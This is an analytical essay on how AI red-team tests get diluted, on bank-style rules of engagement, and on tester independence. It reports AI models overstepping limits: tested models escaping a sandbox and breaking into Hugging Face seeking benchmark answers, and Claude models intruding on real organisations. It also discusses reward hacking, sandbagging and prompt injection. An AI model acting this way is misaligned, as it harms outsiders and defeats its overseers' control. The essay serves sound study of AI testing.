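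Ren and colleagues sort these problems into three kinds. "Organizational resistance" is a refusal to make the changes that a serious finding requires, which is narrower than the definition of resistance above. "Inertia" refers to habits and relationships that stop a red team from looking hard enough, and "mediocracy" means fixing only the worst problems to satisfy a regulator. They also describe red-teaming as low-status work. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, and at one, managers gradually moved the job of reviewing AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they thought less likely to quit.

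The study is good evidence that these things happen, but it cannot show how often. Its seventeen interviewees, some recruited through acquaintances, are not a representative sample, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The researchers relied on participants' memories and did not compare them with test reports or managers' accounts. The keyword lists may reflect Chinese content rules more than red-teaming in general. Deadlines and expensive redesigns are common everywhere, so similar pressure probably exists at American and European developers, but these interviews are not evidence of it.

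### A war game with a reset fleet

An older and much better documented case comes from the US military. Millennium Challenge 2002, a three-week war game, combined computer simulation with live troops and involved more than 13,500 people. US Joint Forces Command wanted to assess a new way of fighting, called rapid decisive operations, in a conflict set in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy force, Red. According to Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, General Kernan, who headed the command, had said publicly that the game was "free play" and that Van Riper could win.

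Van Riper had already complained about an exercise held the year before. War on the Rocks reports that the controllers of that exercise told him the American side, Blue, had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were.

In Millennium Challenge 2002, Red struck first and sank 19 simulated ships within ten minutes, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships and put the rest back into the game. Resetting the fleet was defensible because the live exercises still had to happen and everyone had already seen the attack succeed. The later restrictions damaged the test more. Van Riper listed them in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) and rated how much each would affect the assessment of the new concepts.

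| Restriction on Red | Reason the controllers gave | Van Riper's rating of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| No significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., except in response to Blue | Too few Blue staff to run the game around the clock | Significant |
| No shooting down of a transport aircraft by terrorists | The computer running Blue's deployment schedule had too little memory for changes | Moderate to significant |
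| No chemical weapons | Their use did not fit the Red commander's character; later, Blue's response would have required a higher level of secrecy | Significant |
| From 29 July, orders to Red's forces came from the exercise director | Blue had not yet created the conditions for its landing, and the simulation had to match the live events | Very significant |
| Surrender of Red's troops on two of four islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Moderate alone, very significant together with similar scripting |

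The controllers eventually had to script the Red commander's location as well, because the plan required Blue to reach him on 9 August and Blue could not find him in the simulation.

Kernan defended these decisions at a Pentagon briefing, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He had certain transport aircraft for only 36 hours. In a real war the troops would have waited for a chemical attack to clear, but the game had no time for that, so the controllers refused to let Red use chemical weapons. This practical reason differs from both of the reasons Van Riper recorded.

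Kernan also argued that the fleet's defeat was partly an accident of the simulation. The live ships had to stay in lanes near the coast, and the software placed the simulated fleet there too, although the navy would normally have kept it beyond the horizon. Staff had switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because they kept firing at commercial traffic. If this is right, the game was unfair to both sides at different times, and Red's victory is weaker evidence than it appears.

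Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance. He recommended only two of the four main concepts and said the other two needed more work, which gives his denial some support. Nevertheless, his command claimed in the U.S. Joint Forces Command *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* that the game had provided its "most extensive and realistic assessment" so far. Kernan had mentioned some of the restrictions in public, but Van Riper's full list stayed secret until 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it in response to a request Jones had made eleven years earlier.

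### Six ways to weaken a test

| Form | Example | How it biases the result |
|---|---|---|
| Late start | Red-teaming begins once the product is finished | Testers and managers avoid findings about the basic design, because acting on them would cost too much |
| Short window | Outside testers get a few days | The test misses flaws that take longer to find |
| Narrow scope | Testers check only a list of banned words | A perfect score on the list looks like evidence about everything else |
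| Excluded attack types | Testers may not send attachments | Any weakness that only those attacks would expose stays hidden |
| Hand-picked testers | The company chooses interns, or close colleagues of the builders | Interns may miss difficult flaws, and colleagues may share the builders' assumptions |
| Selective reporting | The company runs several tests and publishes the best result | The system looks stronger than the full set of results would suggest |

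Selective reporting can hide a flaw even when each test is fair. If a system has a serious flaw and five independent tests each have a 50% chance of finding it, there is a 97% chance that at least one test will miss it. A company that controls which results are published could therefore almost always report a clean one.

A short testing window also lowers the chance of finding a flaw. Suppose a flaw takes an average of 400 hours of work to find, and four testers each work eight hours a day, with the same chance of finding it in every hour. They would have a 21% chance of finding it within three days and a 70% chance within three working weeks, and would almost certainly find it within six months.

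These periods roughly match the ones in press reports about OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate the company's models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers were given days for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". When Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

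Comparing six months with a few days may exaggerate the decline in testing time. The six months may cover all of GPT-4's testing, while the few days may be how long particular people had for particular evaluations. METR, a research institute that tests what AI models can do, had three weeks with o3, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*.

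METR still considered its evaluation limited. It said the time was relatively short and that it had used only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected more effort to bring out higher performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's*. A later correction, reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, explains that METR did not mean it had less time than for OpenAI's earlier model o1. METR's statement is therefore good evidence that its test of o3 was short, but the evidence for a general decline at OpenAI comes mostly from unnamed sources.

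Short testing windows continued in 2026, at least at Anthropic, where AISI's test of Claude Opus 4.6 lasted three days. That case doesn't show whether OpenAI now allows more time. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements may let outside assessors start earlier, but starting earlier doesn't guarantee them a particular number of days.

### When a restriction becomes dilution

Every test has restrictions, but only some of them dilute it. A simple criterion is that a restriction dilutes a test if a real attacker would not face it and the developer does not disclose it. The table applies this criterion to the email assistant and the competitor who wants its price list.

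| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Would bind the competitor | Testers have no employee account, and readers know it: a realistic limit | Testers have no employee account, and readers do not know it: poor reporting, but the result still applies to the competitor |
| Would not bind the competitor | Testers may not send attachments, and readers know it: a narrower test | Testers may not send attachments, and readers do not know it: dilution |

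OpenAI's red-teaming contest of August 2025 is a useful case because its restrictions were public. The company offered $500,000 in prizes for flaws in its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, it accepted only flaws that nobody had reported before, and it was interested in areas including these five:

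- reward hacking, where a model earns a good score without doing what its developers intended
- deception and hidden motives
- sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly, and awareness of being evaluated
- misuse of tools and theft of data
- manipulation of the model's written reasoning.

The contest did not emphasise more familiar harms, such as sexual material involving children, misinformation, or users' unhealthy attachment to chatbots.

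A real attacker would have no reason to avoid known flaws, which matters especially for an open-weight model because OpenAI cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded. But OpenAI said openly that the contest excluded known flaws, so it was a legitimate search for new ones. The contest would be misleading only if someone used it as evidence that the models were safe in general. Weedon makes a stronger criticism, that the disclosure left unclear which flaws OpenAI already knew about and whether it had dealt with them. P13's manager imposed much the same rule inside an organisation, and it weakened the test if readers of that red team's results did not know about it.

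Taken literally, the criterion would count a ban on testing at lunchtime, which would rarely change anything. Van Riper rated some restrictions as minor, including the lack of independent reporters in the simulated news. The criterion also seems to miss cases where the developer picks inexperienced testers, because those testers have not been forbidden to do anything. It is better to ask about any condition of the test, including who carries it out.

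Disclosure also has to reach the people who rely on the result. Van Riper gave his superiors a full account within weeks of the fleet's defeat, but members of the public who read the command's claim that the exercise was realistic could not see his account. A condition therefore dilutes a test if it would not constrain the attacker the test represents, could change the result, and is unknown to the people who rely on that result.

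Testing an AI system only after it is finished does not by itself weaken the test, because real attackers also face a finished product. But the delay gives managers a reason to resist, since serious flaws cost more to fix at that stage. They weaken the test if they respond by steering testers away from the design.

The criterion is meant to identify tests that mislead people. A company that discloses that two students tested its product for an afternoon has run a weak test without diluting anything. One could object that this is too lenient on developers, but readers who know the facts can ignore such a test.

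### The weather sensors

The hardest case in the interviews is that of P8, who tested weather-prediction software for a red-teaming contractor. His team broke into the system, paused sensors connected to the AI, and made the system produce false reports of weather disasters. Leaders at first liked the reports because they thought the material could be used for social media promotion, but they later became furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. P8 said that the leaders wanted the blue team (the defenders) to win, and that the blue team had no way to repair the flaw.

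There may have been a good reason to stop. If the sensors supplied real forecasts, pausing them could have delayed a storm warning, and a responsible test has agreed limits to prevent that kind of harm. But Ren and colleagues do not say whether the sensors were live. It is also unclear who gave the order to stop, because they attribute the anger to leaders in one place and to clients in another.

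The criterion treats the order to stop separately from what happened to the finding. A real attacker would have ignored the order. The order could also have changed the result, since more attacks might have revealed more flaws. Whether it diluted the test depends on what the people relying on the result were told. They could judge the system accurately if they learned that the team had paused the sensors, that leaders had then ended the attacks, and that the flaw remained. If they heard only that the defenders had won, the test was badly diluted. The study does not describe the final report, so there isn't enough information to decide.

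Whether stopping an attack counts as resistance depends on the leaders' reasons. It is a safety measure if they stop the attack because it might hurt people, particularly if the team can continue on a copy of the system, but resistance if they stop it because it has exposed a flaw that nobody can fix. P8's account suggests the second reason, since he mentions the leaders' anger and their wish for the blue team to win, but not public safety. This is only his account, though, and a manager worried about the forecasts might have been just as angry.

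### Dilution without bad faith

Dilution can be unintentional because it depends on what readers are led to believe. Kernan's staff had aircraft for 36 hours and could not keep them longer. The testers with keyword lists did their assigned work. A red-teamer who eats lunch with the blue team every day may sincerely believe that the remaining attacks are not worth trying.

Small restrictions can also add up. If five managers each impose one restriction, and each rules out a fifth of the successful attacks left by the earlier ones, only 0.8^5, or about 33%, of the original successful attacks remain. Yet each manager could truthfully say that their restriction left most of the test intact. Van Riper similarly thought that the islands' scripted surrender mattered moderately but that the scripting as a whole mattered a great deal.

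An engineer might exclude attachments from a red-team test because the mail server is fragile, a lawyer might exclude telephone calls to employees, and a product manager might move the deadline forward by a week. The person who writes the summary may not know about every restriction, so an executive may read that the red team found nothing serious without learning how the test was limited or why. Honesty is therefore a poor safeguard against misleading results, although deliberately weakening a test is surely worse because the people responsible will try to hide it.

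### Remedies and the evidence for them

Ren and colleagues want developers to involve red teams from the early stages of design, when changes are still easy to make. This should reduce the resistance that arises when problems are found late and are harder to fix. However, their interviews suggest that testers who spend months with the developers may start to think like them. A developer could keep some testers throughout and bring in others who have never seen the design, but the study did not test either arrangement. Early involvement was also not enough for Van Riper's side, which helped prepare the war game but still had to justify each of Red's capabilities in detail.

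They also recommend bringing in outsiders, who may have new ideas and feel freer to speak. But the two interviewees who described the strongest pressure, P7 and P8, already worked for firms that tested other companies' systems. An outside tester's boss may want another contract from the same client. User research might widen a narrow scope, since red-teamers in the study gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting. Again, nobody has shown that such research leads to better tests.

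The case for better automated tools rests on one interviewee's account. P7 said that his red team, which had been outnumbered by the defenders, started to lead the exercises after it began using an AI model to produce test material in bulk. Most of the other interviewees were less impressed by the available tools. Eleven of the fifteen red-teamers the study counts on this point had high hopes for automation but did not rely on existing products.

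Support from senior leaders is another common recommendation, but Millennium Challenge shows its limits. Kernan had recruited Van Riper because he was controversial and had promised him free play, but the promise was abandoned as soon as it conflicted with the schedule. Kernan concluded afterwards that it was better to test new concepts in simulation, where staff could stop, reset and try again without wasting live troops' time. Software companies can often test a copy of the system instead. In the weather case, a copy would have removed the best reason for stopping.

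Disclosure is probably the easiest remedy. The testers could keep a list, like Van Riper's, of each restriction, who asked for it, why, and its likely effect, and the developer could publish the list with the result. There is no evidence that this would make managers impose fewer restrictions, but it would let readers apply the criterion themselves if the testers write the list and the developer cannot quietly remove entries. For the email assistant, one entry might read: "The IT department asked us not to send attachments because the mail server was fragile, but a competitor could have sent them."

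## Rules that keep a realistic test within bounds

A red team needs some restrictions, because a tester who imitated a criminal in every respect would steal real data, bribe real employees and crash machines that other people need. The rules of engagement are a written agreement that prevents this by setting out what the testers may attack, how, when and under whose authority, and when they must stop.

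Most of these rules make the simulated attacker a little less realistic. Bank regulators have spent more than a decade working out which ones reduce realism the least. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations, which gave AI developers a strong reason to take an interest in such rules.

### What the rules cover

The table gives invented rules for a test of the email assistant, in which the testers play the competitor who wants next year's prices.

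| Clause | Rules for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Targets | The assistant, its mail filter and three sales mailboxes, but not the mail provider's servers, the customers or anyone's private account |
| Permitted methods | Any email from outside, including attachments and false names, but no threats, bribes or damage |
| Authority | The managing director signs, and the mail provider agrees in writing |
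| Who knows | The managing director, the head of IT and one lawyer, but not the sales or security staff |
| Emergency stop | Any of those three can stop the test by telephone; the testers stop themselves if customers' mail is delayed or they find a real intruder |
| Data | A decoy price list replaces the real one, and the testers delete any other mail they obtain |
| Repair and retest | The company plans its repairs within eight weeks, and the testers then repeat every successful attack |

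People can give permission only for what they control. The managing director can let testers attack the assistant, but the mail provider has to agree before anyone touches its servers. The Bank of England's guide *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* advises financial firms to involve the suppliers of important outsourced systems early, if necessary by including them in the small group that knows about the test.

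The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to such tests, rules out blackmail, threats and bribes, along with unauthorised destruction of equipment. A real competitor might well bribe a salesman, so the company can recover some of the realism lost to the ban by assuming that the bribe worked and giving the testers whatever the salesman knows.

A covert test looks like a crime to anyone who notices it. If a security employee spots the odd messages and is about to call the police, someone who knows about the test has to intervene. The ECB therefore wants some of the people who know about the test to be at the top of the chain through which staff report incidents. The people who know can also halt the test at any time if they fear damage.

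Before a test begins, it helps to write down the reasons for stopping it. In the weather sensor case, it was unclear why the leaders stopped the attacks. If the rules had listed "risk to live forecasts" as a reason to stop, the leaders would have had to cite it or admit to another reason.

The clause on repairs is easy to neglect once the test is over. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the EU's detailed testing rules for financial firms, requires a repair plan that describes each flaw and its root cause, the proposed remedy and expected completion date, who is responsible, and the risk of doing nothing. This is a good list, but it doesn't include repeating the attack. An AI system needs a retest that includes close variants of the original attack, because a model retrained to refuse one message may still comply with a reworded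 version.

### How banks surprise their own defenders

In threat-led penetration testing, testers imitate particular attackers who might plausibly target a firm. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators have tested important financial firms this way since 2014 through a programme called CBEST. In the EU, authorities can voluntarily adopt a similar scheme, TIBER-EU, while the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some firms to undergo such tests. These firms include systemically important banks and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, although authorities can exempt a firm if its risks don't justify a test.

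The firm hires a threat intelligence provider, separate from the testers, to study who might attack it and what those attackers could find out beforehand. Under DORA this takes about four weeks. The provider then proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team (the small group inside the firm that manages the test) selects at least three. At most one may involve a fictional future threat. If the provider and the testers belong to the same company, their staff must be kept apart.

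This separation presumably makes it harder for testers to choose an attacker whose methods they already know, or for the bank to choose one it can already stop. But the bank still has considerable influence because it hires both providers and selects the scenarios. DORA limits that influence by requiring a public authority to approve the intelligence report and the attack plan. The authority also assigns an official, called the test manager, to follow the test from start to finish.

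The attacks target the live systems that customers are using. According to the European Commission, this could cause crashes or cause data to be lost or disclosed. Using live systems also lets the test cover the bank's staff and procedures as well as its software. An attack on a copy might show that an alarm works, but not whether the night shift would respond to it.

Staff outside the control team do not normally know that a test is planned or under way because, according to the Commission, defenders who knew would be more alert than usual. Suppose the email company's security staff notice one odd message in five on an ordinary day, but one in two after a warning. An attacker who sends three such messages has a 51% chance of going unnoticed without the warning and a 12.5% chance with it. A test with forewarned defenders would therefore make the company look much safer than it is.

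The control team should be as small as possible. CBEST usually allows one expert for each system under test, and TIBER-EU requires everyone to use code names. If the defenders detect the testers anyway, the control team can propose a way to continue without revealing the exercise.

DORA requires active testing to last at least 12 weeks. AISI's test of Claude Opus 4.6 lasted three days, although it was much narrower. A bank's managers can't end a DORA test on their own if it becomes embarrassing, because the testers, the intelligence provider and the test managers must all agree on when it ends. The head of the control team can suspend a test that threatens to cause damage, but only in exceptional circumstances.

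Even 12 weeks may be too short for testers who have to obey the law. The control team can therefore give them a "leg-up", such as a password or access to the internal network, when they get stuck. The ECB divides an attack into three stages: getting in, moving through the systems, and reaching the target and getting out. Suppose the testers have a 50% chance of completing each of the first two stages in time. Leg-ups would raise their chance of reaching the last stage from 25% to 100%, so the bank could learn about its defences there in every test.

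Testers must log each leg-up, or piece of help, they receive, because a successful attack that needed three is weaker evidence of danger than one that needed none. The ECB also sensibly wants to limit information given in advance to what an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and fewer ethical constraints.

After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the defenders also write one. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides replay it together step by step. They may find that the defenders saw an alarm and dismissed it, or that there was no alarm. They then try other attacks in a joint exercise called purple teaming, which the ECB made mandatory when it aligned TIBER-EU with DORA.

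TIBER-EU tests have no pass mark, which should give managers less reason to resist them. An official signs a statement that the test followed the rules, not that the bank is secure. The Commission also encourages authorities not to have test managers supervise the same bank during the test, although it allows exceptions. CBEST separates testing from supervision less strictly. The regulator's team includes supervisors who use the results to assess the firm's security, so a bank could reasonably worry more about embarrassing results.

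The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) calls the programme "highly effective", but this is a regulator's opinion of its own work. Better evidence would be that banks suffer less from real attacks after taking part. This would be hard to measure because the most important banks are the most likely to be tested and also the most attractive to attackers. For now, the rules are supported mainly by regulators' experience and by the reasons given for each rule, most of which are good.

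### The case for bringing this discipline to AI

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, want AI red-teaming to become a branch of cyber red-teaming, the older practice of imitating attacks on an organisation's computer systems. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Attackers take the easiest way in, whether it leads through an AI model or through ordinary software.
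2. A red team is supposed to imitate attackers.
3. So a red team should be able to attack both.
4. Cyber red teams already have rules of engagement, procedures for reporting flaws and tools for attacking whole systems.
5. Extending these to AI is easier, faster and cheaper than starting again.
6. So AI red-teaming should join the older field.

The first three steps are hard to dispute for a product like the email assistant. The paper supports the fourth by comparing the attack stages reported in 99 AI red-teaming papers and 69 cyber red-teaming papers. None of the AI papers reported a stage in which the two sides agreed on goals and rules before the attack. All of them described an attack on an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did.

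This is good evidence that the two groups publish different kinds of work. It is weaker evidence about how AI companies run their tests, because many papers describe experiments on a model the researchers had downloaded. These researchers have nobody to negotiate with and little need for an emergency stop.

Rules of engagement also give both sides duties. In Sinha and colleagues' scheme, the organisation under test defines the scope and the attacker, offers reasonable legal protection, and allows publication after a grace period. The red team stays within the agreed limits, keeps to the threat model and reports flaws responsibly. The paper uses a case involving OpenAI and Google to show what can happen when companies do not coordinate. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

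The fifth step matters most. Opponents quoted in the paper think AI differs so much from other software that borrowing from cybersecurity would give a young field the wrong structure. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bounty programmes. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities are the same in kind even if the systems differ. That is a good reason to test AI and other software together, but it doesn't show that every cybersecurity rule will work for AI.

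### Where the comparison breaks down

Many AI flaws, such as the vulnerability of image-recognition programs to slightly altered pictures, have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this but note that cybersecurity has permanent flaws too. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, so the industry blocks particular attacks and makes others harder to carry out. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unfixable AI weakness as a class and separately recording each attack that exploits it.

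The usual repair plan still needs changing. If the email assistant sometimes obeys instructions hidden in incoming mail, nobody can promise to fix that by March, but the company can promise to block the assistant from sending mail to unknown addresses by then. This would protect the prices but make the assistant less useful.

Rules for publishing the findings are harder to set. A grace period works well when the developer can repair the flaw before the testers describe it publicly. If no repair is coming, the testers must either stay silent indefinitely or describe an attack that still works. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer delays and wider coordination, especially for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't fix the copies people already have. But a long delay keeps customers from learning about a risk they already face.

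The banks' timetable doesn't suit AI models either. Preparation for a TIBER-EU test may take six months, followed by about four weeks of intelligence work, two or three weeks of planning, at least 12 weeks of attacks and up to 18 weeks of reports and joint exercises. The whole process can take more than a year, not counting the time officials need to assess the reports. Anthropic released two models three weeks apart in September 2026. A year-long test would make more sense for practices that outlast a single model, such as the developer's monitoring, account bans and incident response.

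An authority supervises a bank's test throughout, and DORA can make participation compulsory. AISI has no legal power even to make a company share its model. A developer can copy the small control team and the secrecy, but without a supervising authority, nobody outside the company can object when it narrows the scope or ends the test early.

The comparison is also weak for harms without an attacker, such as a chatbot worsening a user's distress. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists and sociologists in those cases, and supporting testers exposed to disturbing material.

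Rules of engagement are written for red teams made up of people who can be held to them. DORA requires an external red team to have an experienced manager, at least five references and insurance against misconduct. An AI agent that carries out attacks has none of these. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk or to misbehave only in artificial scenarios, though they thought this might change. In 2026, models' behavior provided strong evidence against the claim that they misbehave only in artificial scenarios.

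### When tested models reached real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and the test focused heavily on ExploitGym, a public benchmark. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* reports that it had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to estimate the models' maximum ability.

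OpenAI described the test environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing software packages through an internal server. But the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for the benchmark's solutions. They also reached other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

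OpenAI was testing whether its models could break through computer defences, but it relied on computer defences to contain them, so models that did well enough would get out. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos told IT Brew that such a test belonged in an environment completely cut off from the internet.

Switching off the filters also removed a possible warning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Blocking dangerous requests would have defeated the purpose of the test, but OpenAI could have used similar software to alert its staff without blocking anything. An alarm for any contact with a system outside the agreed targets shouldn't affect the score, and it would be much more useful than an alarm for every attack, which would be useless in a test full of simulated attacks.

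The behaviour that led to the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a report on the company's own findings. OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. It concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued aims their developer had not intended) as of security. Outside researchers also examined the models' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

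OpenAI at first promised strict controls that would limit this kind of testing while it repaired the flaws. Its later plan includes tighter limits on network access, stricter confinement of running programs, regular automated security tests, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a central incident team. These measures address the known failures, but OpenAI had also believed the earlier environment was highly isolated, so someone should test the new one before putting a capable model inside it.

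The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs in three incidents, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how, in each incident, a Claude model working in or with another company's test environment gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

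The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation. The cause was a misconfigured test environment, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the models got past controls meant to isolate them. A rule to attack only simulated targets would probably not have stopped the Claude models, because they mistook real targets for simulated ones.

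Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If each run carried that risk independently, a developer would have a 35% chance of at least one intrusion in 10,000 runs and a nearly 99% chance in 100,000. These estimates are rough, because the six runs belonged to three incidents and so were not fully independent. Still, a failure that is very rare in any one run is a serious problem for a company that tests on this scale.

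Discovery also came late. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. It suspended all cyber evaluations that day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Under DORA, testers must report to the control team and the test managers at least once a week. A weekly check of which outside systems the models had contacted might have revealed the problem in April and perhaps prevented the later incidents.

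Another company's involvement made it less clear who was responsible, but Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Similarly, under TIBER-EU, the organisation that commissions a test is ultimately responsible for the risks, whoever runs it. The OECD summary also reports a temporary halt in AI training, tighter security and organisational changes at Anthropic. The summary is labelled as AI-generated, so its broad wording about training calls for some caution.

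AISI's pause in its highest-risk cyber evaluations showed that government testers had trouble too. A badly contained test can harm outsiders directly and also by delaying tests that might have protected them.

None of these outsiders had agreed to take part. A bank can accept the risk that a test will crash its own payment system, and its supervisor can decide whether the risk to customers is tolerable. OpenAI could not accept a risk on Hugging Face's behalf. So when the attacker is an AI agent, the test environment has to enforce the list of targets, for instance by blocking every connection to an address that isn't on it. TIBER-EU's requirements for testers mention scope and date "kill switches", which presumably disable the testers' tools outside the agreed targets or after the agreed date.

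### What a full simulation leaves out

The obvious remedy after these incidents is to move dangerous tests into a sealed simulation. How much realism the tests lose depends on what the testers build.

| Setting | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Live system whose owner has agreed | Real software, staff, habits and mistakes | Attacks that would stop the business or hurt outsiders |
| Sealed copy of a real system | The software and most of its configuration mistakes | Outside services, incoming work and staff with other things to do |
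| Invented network | Whatever the designers included | Forgotten machines and odd settings that nobody thought to include |

A simulation lacks the accidental weaknesses of a real organisation. A real network may have an old server still running because the one person who knew about it has retired. A designer is unlikely to invent that server, so an attacker in the simulation can't use it. But simulated networks are often easier to attack because, like AISI's Zero Energy, they have no human defenders. A score from a simulation may therefore be too low or too high, and testers often won't know which.

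Sealing the environment also takes away tools. A real attacker can look up a manual or download a program, and the models in OpenAI's test could also do this to some extent. A model that fails because it lacks a common program may be more dangerous than its score suggests. Testers can reduce this problem by copying a large collection of software and documents into the environment beforehand, but the model may still need something they didn't foresee.

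In some respects a simulation can be more realistic than a live test. DORA forbids testers to deliberately interrupt a bank's critical functions, but a criminal demanding a ransom may do just that. In a sealed copy of the bank's systems, testers can let the attack run to the end and watch the bank's staff try to recover. They can also reset the system and repeat the attack, which General Kernan wished he could have done in Millennium Challenge.

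Researchers want a simulation to be convincing because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. But a model that can't distinguish a simulation from the real world may also fail to notice when it has left the simulation, which is apparently what happened to the Claude models. Telling a model that everything it can reach is simulated makes this worse, because the statement becomes false as soon as the containment fails. It would be safer to give the model a list of permitted targets, as bank testers have, and tell it to stop if it finds anything else. A real attacker would have no such list, so this makes the test somewhat less realistic. The test environment must still be sealed in case the model ignores the instruction.

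The choice also depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether a model can break into a well-defended network, a developer could use a sealed copy of a real network, with its owner's permission. This would provide most of the relevant evidence without a real victim. The Hugging Face incident happened during a test with this purpose, so OpenAI would probably have lost relatively little by simulating more.

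Tests of a developer's monitoring are different, because they depend on whether real employees notice an attack during a normal working week. For these tests, a developer could use the banks' method almost unchanged. Outside testers would open ordinary accounts and try to misuse the product, while only a few senior people, and none of the monitoring staff, knew about the test. The testers would record how far they got before being banned and whether they could carry on with a new account. This would help show how well account bans work, a question that AISI's tests at OpenAI left open. The testers would target the developer's own systems, so no outside company would bear the risk.

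## Who sets the scope, pays and publishes

A developer that ran such a test would probably hire the outside testers itself, agree the terms with them and read their report first. Readers would then want to know how independent the testers were, that is, how free they were to reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion. Testers can be independent in one respect and not in another, though companies often call a test "independent" as if it were a yes-or-no matter.

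The issue became pressing in 2026, as developers invited more outsiders into their offices. In an embedded assessment, outside assessors work on the developer's premises with access to its internal systems. They depend on the developer more than a tester with an ordinary account does, because the developer may issue their laptops, arrange their interviews and check their drafts for secrets.

### The parts of independence

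Suppose the company with the email assistant hires an outside firm to find out whether a competitor could get its prices. Someone has to choose and pay the firm, set its questions, decide which employees it may meet, draw the conclusions, and decide what to publish and when. The company could make each of these decisions itself or leave it to the firm.

A company that wants a favorable review can choose a firm known for mild reports. Anthropic and OpenAI select their own reviewers, which worries experts, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI can also, in many cases, approve each member of the teams it invited in November 2026, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

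Payment is the most familiar threat to independence. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, OpenAI said it had sometimes paid private consultants, but that payment did not depend on their findings. Those terms rule out paying only for favourable findings, but the hope of more work could still influence the consultants.

METR takes no money for its risk assessments but does accept access and free use of models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of free model use in the investigation that followed the Hugging Face breach. This is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million that donors committed to METR in the six months to August 2026 (METR, *Updates*, 2026). METR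 could probably have paid for that use itself, but it could not have bought access to unreleased models or internal records, so access is the most valuable thing the developer provides.

Whoever sets the scope of a test limits what it can find. OpenAI describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing, in which the laboratories apply their own methods to a particular capability or risk. A team that agrees to examine biological risk may design an excellent test and still never learn that the model deceives its users. Access to staff also matters, because employees know things that nobody has written down. If the outside firm can talk only to the email assistant's product manager, it may not hear from a night-shift engineer that the filter keeps crashing.

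According to OpenAI's survey answers, evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran on a released model, but results from before the release were confidential or needed prior approval. OpenAI also had the final say over its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. Outside teams could therefore reach their own conclusions, but OpenAI decided how much of them readers saw. Delaying a result can make it almost as useless as withholding it. For example, a report that the email assistant leaks prices is of little use to the sales staff if it comes out after the bids have closed.

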